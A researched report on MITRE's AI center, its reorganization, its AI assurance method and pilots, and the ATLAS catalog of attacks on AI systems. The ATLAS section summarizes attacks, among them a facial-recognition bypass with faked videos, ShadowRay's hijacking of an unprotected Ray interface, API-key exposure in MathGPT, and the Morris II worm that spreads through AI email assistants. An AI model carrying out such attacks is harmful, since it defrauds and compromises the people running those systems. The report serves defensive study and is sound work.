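# MITRE's AI and Autonomy Innovation Center and its leading AI security researchers

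## What is MITRE's AI and Autonomy Innovation Center, and where does it stand now?

MITRE is a US not-for-profit corporation that runs six research centers for the federal government, in fields from defense and aviation to health and tax administration. Its AI and Autonomy Innovation Center brought together the company's specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) and in self-directing machines such as drones, and lent them to all six centers. MITRE reorganized its technical staff in 2026, and this work now appears to be part of a larger unit, the Center for AI, Cyber, and Digital.

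Four people come up repeatedly. Charles Clancy is MITRE's chief technology officer, and Douglas Robbins heads the Center for AI, Cyber, and Digital. Christina Liaghati leads ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. Mikel Rodriguez used to run the AI and Autonomy Innovation Center. Nearly everything public about the center comes from MITRE's own web pages, press releases and job notices. These are decent evidence of names, dates and reporting lines, but much weaker evidence of how good the work is.

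### What an FFRDC is

The six research centers are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which private organizations run for government agencies under long-term agreements. The agency that funds an FFRDC and is responsible for its use is its sponsor. The model dates to World War II, when the government wanted outside scientists to work on radar and the atomic bomb. In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, Gallo (2026) counted 41 FFRDCs in February 2026. Together they performed about 17% of all federally financed research and development in fiscal year 2024, or more than $31 billion.

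An agency is supposed to use an FFRDC only for a long-term technical need that neither its own staff nor an ordinary contractor can meet as well. As Gallo explains, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to the contractor running an FFRDC, so it can recruit engineers whom an agency would struggle to get. An agreement lasts up to five years, but the sponsor can keep renewing it, and one Department of Energy laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. Such a long relationship also lets staff get to know the agency's systems and answer its questions quickly. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center and whether someone else could do the job.

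An FFRDC is barred from competing with industry because it has access to information that other companies don't. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the revised federal purchasing rules, it has special access to government data, employees and facilities, and to suppliers' confidential data. Suppose an agency asks its FFRDC to help it choose between three companies' radar designs. The FFRDC's engineers read all three. If they could then bid for the next radar contract, they would have an unfair advantage, and companies would be reluctant to share their designs again. So the FFRDC must stay free of conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsor, and not compete for any federal contract except the contract to operate an FFRDC.

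In the older rule, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, the government had put part of this more softly: it was "not the Government's intent" that an FFRDC use its privileged access to compete. The new text is a plain "must not." The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* (2026) put the revised rules into force for defense contracts on February 1, 2026. (Department of War is a secondary name that the Department of Defense uses under an executive order.)

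MITRE (2025) summarizes the rules for the public: "By law, FFRDCs can't manufacture products or compete directly with industry." This is roughly right but omits two points. An FFRDC may work for agencies other than its sponsor when the private sector cannot supply the work. The ban on competing for contracts also does not apply to the parent organization, so the MITRE corporation may compete for work outside its FFRDCs. Gallo lists competition with private firms among the issues for Congress, along with "mission creep," the drift of a center into work beyond its original purpose.

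### Six research centers and one pool of specialists

MITRE's *R&D Centers* page pairs the six FFRDCs with these sponsors:

| FFRDC | Sponsor |
|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of War |
| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service, with Veterans Affairs, Social Security and Commerce as co-sponsors |
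| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security |
| The Health FFRDC | Department of Health and Human Services |
| National Cybersecurity FFRDC | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |

Each FFRDC has leaders who manage its sponsor relationship and program of work, but many of the specialists worked elsewhere. In July 2020 MITRE moved nearly half of its workforce into a new organization, MITRE Labs, under Clancy, to extend its work across the FFRDCs (MITRE, 2020). MITRE Labs grouped its staff by subject into innovation centers, such as those for software engineering, electronics and AI. By October 2024 MITRE counted more than 4,000 technical staff in these centers. For example, if the Internal Revenue Service wanted help testing a model that flags suspicious tax returns, the Center for Enterprise Modernization would hold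 the agreement and the AI center could lend people who know how to test models.

The evidence suggests that the AI center supplies specialists and methods rather than deciding what AI research all six FFRDCs do.

The decision is largely not MITRE's to make. All work that an agency places with an FFRDC must fit that FFRDC's purpose, and for defense FFRDCs, Gallo notes, the primary sponsor must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract. MITRE's own descriptions also suggest that the center's role is to supply expertise. In December 2021, MITRE described the innovation centers as delivering "deep technical capabilities and subject matter expertise." In February 2026, it advertised for a director of its AI, Autonomy and Data division, apparently the center under a new name. The director was to build partnerships with MITRE's program leaders "to provide needed integrated capabilities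 to solve sponsor problems."

MITRE also has an internal research program, separate from the tasks that sponsors set. The AI center did not control this funding either. Clancy took over the program when he became MITRE's chief technology officer in October 2023, and the 2026 notice offered the division's director only "a role in shaping" the company's internal investments. MITRE's *Our Capabilities* page also listed its emerging technology and modeling centers under AI, alongside the AI center. New AI work can also come through a sponsor. MITRE described its AI research centers with NIST as building on the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which it already ran for that agency.

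There is some coordination. In a job notice for a director, MITRE said it wanted the division to apply lessons from one sponsor's problems to another's and to develop a "broad and deep" internal research program. The notice describes what MITRE hoped a director would do and isn't evidence that any director has done it. Even those hopes did not extend to directing AI research at the six FFRDCs.

### What the center works on

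On MITRE's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy Innovation Center* page, the company gives the center's aim as the "effective, assured, and responsible application of AI in critical government missions." It lists nine capabilities:

- AI assurance, MITRE's term for finding and managing the risks of a system that contains AI
- testing and evaluating AI systems
- language technology, meaning software that handles human speech and text
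- generative AI, which produces text, images or code
- machine perception, or making sense of what cameras and other sensors pick up
- robotics and autonomy, which MITRE also calls embodied AI
- applied AI that can work at large scale
- decision making with help from AI
- teamwork between people and AI

The list covers most of applied AI, so a few projects give a better idea of the work. Projects are matched to capabilities here by subject; MITRE often credits such work to the company or to a laboratory.

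MITRE uses generative AI to help update old government software. MITRE's *Artificial Intelligence, Real Innovation* (2025) puts federal spending on technology and cybersecurity at $100 billion a year, 80% of it for operations and upkeep. In the process MITRE built, large language models help convert old code to new, and human experts do the parts the models cannot. MITRE offers the process for license, which is one way to get its work into use, since it is not allowed to sell products.

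In June 2025, MITRE partnered with a company called Gambit to test autonomous ground and air systems, first for homeland security and possibly later for defense. The work was again divided between program and specialists. Yosry Barsoum, who runs MITRE's homeland security work, spoke for the project, and the testing drew on MITRE's robotics teams.

The decision-making work is closer to social science. In May 2023, MITRE announced that its researchers Paul Lehner and Ozgur Eris would lead research on why people and organizations do or do not adopt AI advice, as part of an institute funded by the National Science Foundation. MITRE cited a survey it conducted with the Harris Poll, in which only 48% of Americans thought AI was safe and secure.

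Much of this depends on the Federal AI Sandbox, a shared supercomputer that MITRE built with the chipmaker Nvidia and that can train large language models. In May 2026, MITRE (2026) reported a project with The Weather Company that uses the Sandbox to improve AI weather forecasts. MITRE also opened an AI Assurance and Discovery Lab in March 2024.

### From innovation center to the Center for AI, Cyber, and Digital

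The center's size and its place among MITRE's innovation centers have to be pieced together from dated documents. In a 2024 job notice, *AI Autonomous Systems and Robotics Expert*, MITRE called the center "200 strong and growing." It was then one of 15 or 16 innovation centers. MITRE's October 2024 fact sheet gives both numbers but lists 15 names, and *Discovery, Innovation, and Solutions*, from December 2025, lists the same 15. The 16 was probably an error rather than a sign that a center had since closed.

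Two months later the name changed, at least in recruiting. A February 2026 notice for a director described an "Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy and Data Technical Division" within MITRE Labs, which "will encompass 300 or more employees" in Virginia, Massachusetts and elsewhere. That would be an increase of about half in two years. Some of the increase may come from hiring, since MITRE also called the division growing, but some may come from data scientists transferred from other units, since the new name includes "Data".

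MITRE used the old and new names at the same time for some months. *Lead engineer* (2026), a MITRE job notice from April, placed the company's Trustworthy and Secure AI Department in the new division, and MITRE (2026) did so again on May 23. But the old center's web page was still up in May, and late that month MITRE was still hiring for a "Cyber Operations & Effects Innovation Center."

On August 6, MITRE (2026) put Glenn Daly in charge of a "new Center for Engineering and Analysis," the clearest sign of a wider reorganization. His teams cover networks, systems engineering, modeling, electronics and emerging technologies, all of which previously had their own innovation centers. By September, MITRE's *Our Board of Trustees* page, which also lists the company's executives, listed Robbins as vice president of the Center for AI, Cyber, and Digital. Clancy was now senior vice president for technology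 and engineering as well as chief technology officer. No executive on the page had his old title, general manager of MITRE Labs.

MITRE does not seem to have said publicly what became of the AI and Autonomy Innovation Center, but it is fairly safe to infer that Robbins's center succeeded it. Robbins led all the innovation centers in his previous post, according to MITRE's *Douglas Robbins* page. Daly's new center took in several of the old fields, and Robbins's probably did the same with AI and cybersecurity.

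The job notices also suggest that teams carried on under new names. In 2024 the center had a Robotics and Autonomous Systems Department. In May 2026 MITRE was hiring for an Autonomous and Intelligent Systems Department with nearly the same duties and the same three examples of growth areas: maritime autonomy, healthcare robotics and space robotics. The evidence is weakest for placing the division within Robbins's center. Its subject matter fits, but no organization chart is public.

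The Trustworthy and Secure AI Department is the part of the division closest to AI security. Its staff do AI red teaming, which means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find weaknesses, and they develop defenses against such attacks. In April 2026, MITRE sought an engineer for the department to look for vulnerabilities in "real-world national security systems," work with military and intelligence sponsors, and use and extend ATLAS. The post required a top-secret clearance and a polygraph test, so much of what the department finds will presumably never be public.

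### Who has led it

Rodriguez is the only head of the center named in the sources. He trained in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. UT Austin's undated profile *Mikel Rodriguez* describes him as both directing the center and leading the Defense Department's AI Red Team. Rodriguez writes on his website that he built that team and co-created ATLAS. He then left for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he co-founded and led a team working on the secure deployment of the most advanced models. He also worked on Google's Gemini models.

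On July 30, 2025, MITRE (2025) announced his return as a MITRE Fellow, a senior technical post that doesn't include running the center. A February 2026 copy of his website still described the DeepMind job in the present tense, but the same page opens by saying he is "directing high-risk scientific and technical initiatives," which is almost word for word how MITRE describes what its Fellows do. He most likely updated the top of the page and left the rest. In September 2025 MITRE wrote that he "rejoins us" after Google, so he probably works at MITRE now, though no later source confirms it.

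It is unclear who ran the center after him. MITRE named no past or present head when it advertised for a director in February 2026, at a salary of $269,600 to $404,400, and it does not appear to have announced an appointment since. Robbins is the most senior person whose title covers the work, and his center includes cybersecurity and digital technology as well as AI.

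## What does MITRE mean by AI assurance, and how is an agency supposed to carry it out?

MITRE's main account of AI assurance is a June 2024 paper, *AI Assurance*, by Robbins, Eris and three other MITRE staff. *AI Assurance* defines the term as a process for "discovering, assessing, and managing risk throughout the life cycle" of a system that contains AI, so that it "operates effectively to the benefit of its stakeholders." Ozgur Eris, the second author, was then managing director of the AI and Autonomy Innovation Center, so the center has had at least one head besides Rodriguez.

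Robbins and colleagues define effective operation as a system doing its job and giving people valid results that help them reach their goals. Assurance therefore covers more than safety. A hospital robot that wastes nurses' time may never hurt anyone, but the wasted time still counts as a risk. Most of the method comes from existing standards for managing risk and keeping machinery safe, and Robbins and colleagues call its attention to effectiveness its unique feature.

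### Why assurance covers a whole system

An agency should assure the whole system in use, not just the AI model inside it. Robbins and colleagues think it is neither useful nor feasible to assure AI in general, since the risks depend on what a system is for and where people use it. For example, even if the usual faults of large language models are well known, an agency that wants to use one to answer questions about veterans' benefits still has to find out how a wrong answer could harm a veteran.

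A model's exchanges with sensors, other software and people can also cause faults that no test of the model alone would reveal. In slides from August 2024, MITRE (2024) described its assessment of systems that check identity documents at airports and similar places. Measuring the model's accuracy could not reveal one of the risks, which was that people would trust the system too much, or so little that they hardly used it.

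### The four steps

An agency should complete four steps before it deploys a system, and repeat them until the system reaches the level of assurance the agency wants. Suppose a benefits agency is buying software that uses a model to flag applications that may be fraudulent.

The agency first discovers its assurance needs. Its program office, which buys the system and oversees its use, works with the developers and future users to describe the problem, the proposed system and the ways people might misuse it. They also look at what has gone wrong with similar systems. A caseworker might point out that a wrongly flagged applicant could wait weeks for money, a harm that a developer looking only at the model's accuracy could miss. This step produces a description of the system, a set of testable requirements, and a schedule showing who will do the remaining work.

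Next, developers and subject experts estimate how severe and how likely each harm would be and how much of it the agency can tolerate, then rank the risks. These early estimates are rough and mainly show which risks need careful testing. The ranking depends more on the agency's mission than it would in ordinary risk management. For example, a benefits agency would rank payment delays high even if they hardly mattered elsewhere.

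Testers then evaluate the risks by testing each component alone, then the whole system, then the system with real users and under working conditions. In a government purchase, the program office picks the testing organization, but the testers should work independently. Early in development, a test can be as simple as letting users try a paper mock-up. The results complete the risk assessment or show that another round is needed.

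The last step is to manage the risks. The agency can avoid a risk, reduce it, share it or transfer it. Some measures are technical, such as changing the model, and others are procedural, such as requiring a caseworker to check every flag. Testers then measure the system again, and the agency records the remaining risk and writes the rules for running the system after deployment.

Once the system is in use, monitors watch the risks and warn the program office and regulators if they become unacceptable. Robbins and colleagues present this division of labor as an example and expect each agency to draw up its own. The process has no fixed threshold for passing, and each agency decides how much risk to accept. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks standards for matching the level of assurance to the stakes.

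### What goes into the AI Assurance Plan

The agency records everything it learns in its AI Assurance Plan, which stays with the system for its whole life. The plan also sets out what people must do.

| Part of the plan | Contents | Step that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the assurance work | Activities, resources and deadlines; who does and approves the work; the agency's AI policies and what they imply | Discovering needs |
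| Describing the system | The problem, the system and its expected uses; testable requirements; the risk assessment | Discovering needs, except the risk assessment, which grows over the other three steps |
| Keeping the system assured | Procedures for sharing records, controlling versions, making changes, handling problems, monitoring and testing | Managing risks |

The third part matters most once the system is running. If the benefits agency's supplier retrains the fraud model, the plan should already state who reviews the change, which tests they repeat and whether the agency must go through the four steps again.

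An agency can also stop after the first step. In MITRE's pilots, the report from that step was useful by itself because it could help people deal with problems early.

### A pilot study: the hospital robot

MITRE tried the process on five systems: a policy search tool, a program that recommends courses of action, a microscope with built-in AI, a biometric system and a hospital robot. Robbins and colleagues describe only the robot in detail.

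The robot is meant to take patients' vital signs without touching them. A clinician gives it a task, and it drives to the right room, finds the right patient, measures the vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. MITRE bought a general-purpose robot and wrote the navigation and measurement software itself.

The team first drew up the management part of an assurance plan, then described the system while building it. It noticed that patients and clinicians would have to accept the robot, so it also tried to avoid behavior that was merely annoying. Many of the risks it listed turned out to be unimportant, but two hazards stood out:

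- The robot could identify the wrong patient. The readings would then go into the wrong medical record, and a patient could get the wrong treatment.
- The robot could get lost. This would mostly delay care and waste time, but the team expected it to happen often.

Tests supported both judgments, so the team changed the design. The robot now checks identity in several ways, such as by wristband, name and date of birth, as hospital staff do. It would measure the wrong person only if several unlikely failures happened together. To keep the robot from getting lost, the team added a separate positioning system, much like indoor GPS, that checks the robot's estimate of its location.

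New parts can fail in new ways, so the team repeated the process and found 58 risks in the completed system. It tested them offline, in simulation, on the robot itself and with human participants. It concluded that the risks were adequately controlled and identified further improvements to particular components. It also wrote a plan for future changes, with a review, automatic tests and possibly more evaluation before anyone alters the system. But it did not put this plan or the other long-term procedures into practice.

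The pilots show that people can follow the process on very different systems and that it can reveal problems worth fixing. The microscope may be better evidence than the robot, because a commercial company built it. MITRE's team altered images to mimic poor focus, bad lighting and lens faults, and found that these changes interfered with identifying potentially cancerous cells. The team suggested that the company refine the product before clinical use.

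The pilots can't show that the process works better than what hospitals and agencies already do. MITRE reports no comparison in which a second team assessed the same systems with an ordinary safety method, so we can't tell how many of the 58 risks such a method would have found, or how many risks both would have missed. In the robot's case, MITRE was also the developer, tester and judge. Robbins and colleagues give no error rates, such as how often the robot picked the wrong patient before and after the redesign.

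The pilots were also "lightweight, rapid investigations," and the robot's long-term procedures were planned but not carried out. The pilots therefore provide little evidence about managing risk throughout a system's life, which is a central part of MITRE's definition.

### The AI Assurance and Discovery Lab

MITRE ran the pilots in its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which it opened at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia, on March 25, 2024. Miles Thompson, a robotics engineer, led the lab when it opened. MITRE created it because agencies had often asked Thompson and his co-workers for "one-off" assessments of AI, according to a Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes (2024). The lab can take 50 participants in person and 4,000 remotely. MITRE does not seem to have published how many systems the lab can assess in a year.

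MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab* page says an agency can bring the lab anything from an idea to a system already in use. Staff can red-team a system or test language models in a separate environment. Two rooms have equipment for observing how people work with an AI system, and software records what the users do. Staff can also search a database of assurance methods and past investigations. For heavy computing, the lab can use the Federal AI Sandbox, which had 248 Nvidia H100 chips in August 2024.

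When the lab opened, MITRE planned to admit private companies "soon" as well as federal agencies. Clancy told FedScoop that the lab was a place to pilot tools that different sectors could then adapt. MITRE lists a healthcare assurance lab at UMass, dated April 2024, as following its blueprint.

No independent assessment of the lab appears to be public. The closest thing is a set of assurance pilots that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, ran with MITRE. In March, NIH (2026) reported that biomedical researchers lacked clear, standard guidance and often relied on tools they had built themselves. NIH and MITRE recommended a shared assurance lab for them.

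This study covered medical research in general, not the McLean lab, and MITRE helped write the recommendation. It still suggests that MITRE's process had not become the standard guidance in that field nearly two years after publication.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

The four steps cover how an agency should look for risks, but not how it should argue that it has dealt with enough of them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by organizing the work around claims. Ariel Kapusta, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, wrote it with colleagues from the Defense Department's AI office and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

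A claim is a statement that stakeholders must have enough confidence in before they treat a system as assured. The main claim is always that, within its defined scope, the system will do what it is meant to do, without unacceptable risk, for its whole life. Developers divide this into narrower claims. Evidence is material that supports a claim, such as test results, audits, simulations or records of where the training data came from. The argument explains why the evidence shows that the claim is true, and the argument and evidence together form an assurance case.

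One claim about the hospital robot could be that it will not put readings in the wrong patient's record. The evidence could include trials of the identity checks. The argument would have to include a reason why the checks are unlikely to fail together. For example, if the robot read the name and date of birth off the wristband, one misprinted wristband could cause all three checks to fail.

The work has three phases. Developers prepare by writing down the claims and deciding what evidence they need and who will approve it. They then test and improve the system until the approvers accept the case for the main claim. After deployment, they monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when unexpected risks appear.

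Much of this method overlaps with the four steps, and both include an assurance plan. It mainly adds a definite finishing point. A system counts as assured only when reviewers have accepted the case under rules the developers set in advance.

The claims also bring together offices that usually work separately. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers who look only for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Neither group would notice that a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

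Acceptance isn't proof, though, because Kapusta and colleagues leave the roles, test methods and acceptable level of risk to each organization, so an undemanding reviewer could accept a poorly supported case. They also write that practical use requires more detail on the steps and how they fit existing policies.

In September 2025, MITRE staff members Pomales and Charnetzki offered testers more concrete guidance in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, which proposed a set of checklists for the Defense Department. One checklist question is whether the program has defined limits for the hardware. If it has, testers should test up to those limits. If it hasn't, they should run the hardware until it fails. Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate the checklists in pilots.

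### More than 50 frameworks and no standard

MITRE's process is one of many an agency could use. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on AI assurance, with no standard approach among them. The frameworks differ even on basic categories. One well-known review treats safety and security as a single theme, while NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risk, pairs security with resilience and treats safety separately. Some frameworks also have circular definitions. As a result, an agency and its supplier can use the same word for different things, and two frameworks can lead to different requirements for the same system.

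MITRE responded by mapping what the frameworks contain. Ward and colleagues reviewed about 50 documents, drew terms from the ten most comprehensive, and sorted them into 11 categories, such as safe, secure, accountable and equitable, with 66 specific needs under them. They then checked the map against other frameworks until it needed no more changes. They call it a "first step" toward a standard and intend it to supplement an agency's own framework.

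The map only partly answers the objection. An agency can use it to find what its own framework leaves out, but not to decide which needs matter most for a given system or how to test for them. The 66 needs also include repeats, such as "transparent", which appears under seven of the 11 categories. Without repeats, there are about 50. The source documents date from mid-2023 or earlier, before much of the recent growth in AI agents.

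Others are still proposing their own solutions. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a prototype that includes interviews, a scale for rating a system against best practices and a report template that draws on business accounting. It assigns the work to an outside party to prevent conflicts of interest, whereas MITRE's process also allows internal testers. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists argued in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by AI companies or vendors they select.

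### Trustworthiness and the emphasis on adoption

In slides from December 2024, Liaghati and Baker (2024) divide AI assurance into seven properties. (Jon Baker directs the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does joint research on cyber defense.) A trustworthy system is:

- secure: nobody can tamper with it, steal it or easily get around it
- equitable: it does not promote harmful biases
- interpretable: people can understand its outputs in the setting where they use them
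- robust: it performs in varying conditions
- privacy-enhanced: it lets people control how others use their information
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- reliable: it performs consistently and is available when people need it

They note that this is one way to divide the subject and not a complete list. MITRE had used the same seven in its August 2024 slides about the lab.

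MITRE's newer web pages have no such list. In 2026, MITRE's *AI Assurance* page gave almost the same definition of assurance as the 2024 paper, but without the word "effectively." On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, MITRE said its goal was to "foster AI adoption" and listed adoption before assurance among its priorities. Neither page mentioned equity.

The dated documents don't show a shift from fairness to adoption, because MITRE already wanted more adoption in 2024. Robbins and colleagues included it among the lab's aims that June, and MITRE argued in its August slides that agencies' needs "necessitate rapid AI adoption." In a September 2025 newsletter, MITRE (2025) promoted AI as a way to improve efficiency, then added: "But first, assurance."

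MITRE's work also continued to address bias. The checklist by Pomales and Charnetzki, also from September 2025, covers whether a system's requirements identify possible biases at the start and specify how to reduce them. Kapusta and colleagues list biased data among the main challenges for assurance, though mostly because it can make a system perform badly or mislead its testers.

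## What has Christina Liaghati's ATLAS work established about attacks on AI systems?

ATLAS gives good evidence that people already attack systems containing AI, sometimes for large sums, and that some attackers get in through the ordinary software around the model. It can't show how common such attacks are, and it offers little evidence about which defenses stop them. ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, is a catalog that MITRE modeled on ATT&CK, its older public catalog of how attackers break into ordinary computer systems.

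### Liaghati's roles

Liaghati has a master's degree in physics and a doctorate in engineering, and worked at the defense company Raytheon before MITRE, according to her interview on The Secure Developer podcast, *The Need For Diverse Perspectives In AI Security With Dr. Christina Liaghati*, from about the end of 2023.

Liaghati's first known post at the AI and Autonomy Innovation Center was operations manager under Rodriguez, a title Eidson gives her in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, an undated MITRE article from about 2021. In 2023 she was still operations manager, with AI strategy added to her title, and oversaw ATLAS. She told SC Media that year that people often mistook her for Rodriguez's assistant and asked her to schedule meetings.

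The Australian Cyber Conference's *Christina Liaghati* (2024) lists her as manager of the Trustworthy and Secure AI Department, which has more than 50 scientists and engineers. GW Engineering's *Alumna Christina Liaghati Named 2025 Fed100 Honoree* (2025) repeats MITRE's description of her as co-founder and leader of ATLAS.

Liaghati probably still leads the ATLAS catalog, since MITRE doesn't appear to have announced a successor. The latest evidence of her in the role is Liaghati's *MITRE ATLAS* (2025), a September 2025 talk at NIST. No talk of hers from 2026 seems to be public. MITRE's 2026 posts about ATLAS don't name a leader, and neither does the listing for a July webinar, Infosec Conferences' *Advancing MITRE ATLAS Through Collaborative R&D* (2026).

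### From a threat matrix to ATLAS

Liaghati says ATLAS began with a conversation with a government sponsor, which led MITRE to work with Microsoft and about a dozen other organizations. In the fall of 2020 they released the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix. Eidson names 11 partners besides Microsoft, including IBM, Nvidia, Airbus and the University of Toronto. Eidson also cites a 2020 Microsoft report in which 89% of organizations lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their machine learning systems.

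The matrix became ATLAS with version 2.0. Eidson dates the release to spring 2021, but June 2021 is the better date because it comes from MITRE (2021), a log of updates to the catalog, which lists the official launch of the ATLAS website that month. The two dates may not conflict, since spring lasts until about June 20.

MITRE and Microsoft added attacks on generative AI to ATLAS in November 2023. MITRE (2023) said then that the project involved "well over 100" organizations. By December 2024, Liaghati and Baker counted more than 150 "engaged in" ATLAS, which may mean only that these organizations use its tools.

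### How the catalog is built

ATLAS has four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as gathering resources or causing damage.
- A technique is a way of achieving it. For example, an attacker who wants to cause damage might corrupt the data that a model learns from. Some techniques have narrower versions, called sub-techniques.
- A mitigation is a measure that could prevent a technique from working, such as keeping logs of who uses a model.
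- A case study describes one attack or demonstration step by step and links the steps to techniques.

The ATLAS matrix is a chart with tactics as column headings and techniques underneath. A defender can use it to check whether each technique would work on their own system.

| Version | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | not given | 13 |
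| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |

The first two rows come from MITRE's logs, with the second taken from *Updates* (2025). The third comes from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI that cites MITRE's change log. Current numbers are probably higher, because version 5.4.0 added more techniques against AI agents in February 2026 and MITRE has since moved to monthly releases.

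The catalog gained 18 techniques in about two months in late 2025. Attackers are unlikely to have invented them all in that time, so much of the increase must come from people documenting more of what attackers could already do. MITRE had recently begun working with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, to add techniques in that field. Vectra AI takes the catalog's growth as a sign that threats are evolving faster, but the growth doesn't show that.

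### A case study: fooling a tax office's camera

One of Liaghati's favorite examples is a theft from the Shanghai tax authority, whose system used facial recognition to check who was logging in. Two people bought photographs and personal details of real citizens on the black market. They turned the photographs into crude videos of faces that blinked and moved, and altered a cheap phone to present a video instead of its camera's live picture. ATLAS classifies these steps as resource development, meaning preparation for an attack.

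They then used the videos to evade the facial recognition model and register accounts in other people's names. With that access they sent invoices from a shell company and stole $77 million over two and a half years.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the weakness, because the model was matching real citizens' faces to their records, as designed. The system also needed a way to tell a live person from a video.

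Liaghati describes the case in two ways. She told The Secure Developer that the facial recognition system hadn't failed, then said that the videos were enough to fool it because nobody had designed it for such cases. Which description fits depends on whether the model or the system around it is supposed to detect fake videos. This matters for her wider argument because the same theft can count as an attack on the model or on the system around it.

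### Are attackers already at work?

Liaghati's main public argument is that attacks on AI are happening now and that organizations have only a short time to prepare. She compares the present to the early internet, before the first major worm exposed how badly people had designed their systems. She says attackers don't yet need advanced methods because easy ones still work, but she expects attackers to become more sophisticated as defenses improve.

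Her best evidence is the tax theft and ShadowRay, an attack campaign against Ray, which is software for running AI work on groups of computers. One of Ray's interfaces accepted jobs without checking whether the sender had permission. Security scans left this problem out because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or an intended feature. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), a post Liaghati co-wrote, reports that unknown attackers exploited the interface for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

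The cost of ShadowRay is less certain. Colter and colleagues estimate almost $1 billion for the hijacked computing, while Liaghati and Baker put the financial impact at over $1 billion. Neither source explains its calculation, so the figures are at best a rough guide to scale.

Many of the other examples are demonstrations. The three generative AI cases that MITRE summarized in November 2023 describe weaknesses that users or researchers found, and none of the summaries mentions a criminal using them. In one, a researcher exploited MathGPT, a website that answered math questions by running code that a language model wrote. The researcher could access the site's secret key for the language model, which a thief could have used to run up charges. The site fixed the problem after learning of it.

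Short descriptions of her talks can obscure the distinction. The "recent malicious attacks" listed on NIST's page for Liaghati's September 2025 talk include some on generative AI that need no action by a user. This sounds like Morris II, an experimental worm that spreads between AI email assistants by getting them to copy its instructions into their replies. Liaghati and Baker's 2024 slides correctly labeled it an exercise. Morris II shows that such a worm can work, but not that anyone has released one.

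### Attacks on the system around the model

At NIST, Liaghati also described attacks on the systems that host AI rather than on the models. She had said in the earlier podcast interview that in many real attacks "the models are performing as designed," and the trouble comes from how people connect them to other software. Thieves rarely need the patterned glasses and hoodies that researchers had discussed for years as ways to confuse computer vision.

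ShadowRay and MathGPT both support this. The ShadowRay attackers didn't need to understand any AI model, because they could send jobs to unprotected computers. MathGPT's model did what a user asked, and the danger came from running the code it wrote with too few restrictions.

In 2023 Liaghati told SC Media that traditional cybersecurity methods reduce AI risks much less than people assume. That is in some tension with her argument that most attackers exploit poor basic security. If they do, better basic security should stop many of them. An access check would have blocked the route into Ray, and limits on what MathGPT's code could do would have reduced the damage to it.

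Her two claims are compatible if they apply to different attacks. Ordinary security can protect the computers that host a model, but it can't do much about a model that has learned from corrupted data. Liaghati points out that developers often can't patch such a weakness like a software bug, and may have to return to the design stage and retrain the model. She therefore wants security staff involved from the start instead of just before launch. She also thinks that showing people how AI's risks are managed could speed up adoption.

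It's harder to say whether attacks on the systems around a model really are more common than attacks on the model itself, because some attacks are easier to notice. An intruder who mines cryptocurrency on a company's computers runs up a large bill, while someone who slightly corrupts a model's training data may leave no obvious sign. The known cases could therefore overrepresent the first kind of attack.

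### Secure AI and the incident-sharing scheme

To address this lack of data, Liaghati wants organizations to share information about their own incidents. The main effort is Secure AI, a project started with industry in 2024 by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which asked companies at the launch for expertise, funding and incident data (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2024). The first phase had 15 partners, including Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike. The second had 16, ten of which had taken part in the first. Several partners sell security products, so they know the attacks well but also benefit if customers worry about attacks.

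In September 2024 the project opened a website for reporting AI incidents, meant for a community of trusted contributors who send MITRE reports under a data-sharing agreement. A report can cover the AI components involved, the affected system and users, the attacker, and how the attack was detected. Contributors can also submit successful red-teaming exercises. MITRE keeps the reports in a protected database and can anonymize the data before sharing it with the community.

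Colter and colleagues compare the scheme to CVE, a public list of software flaws, and ASIAS, which pools aviation safety data. MITRE runs both. A bank that would never publicly admit to a break-in might report it to a neutral body if other banks would learn only how it happened. Enough reports could also show trends that no single company can see.

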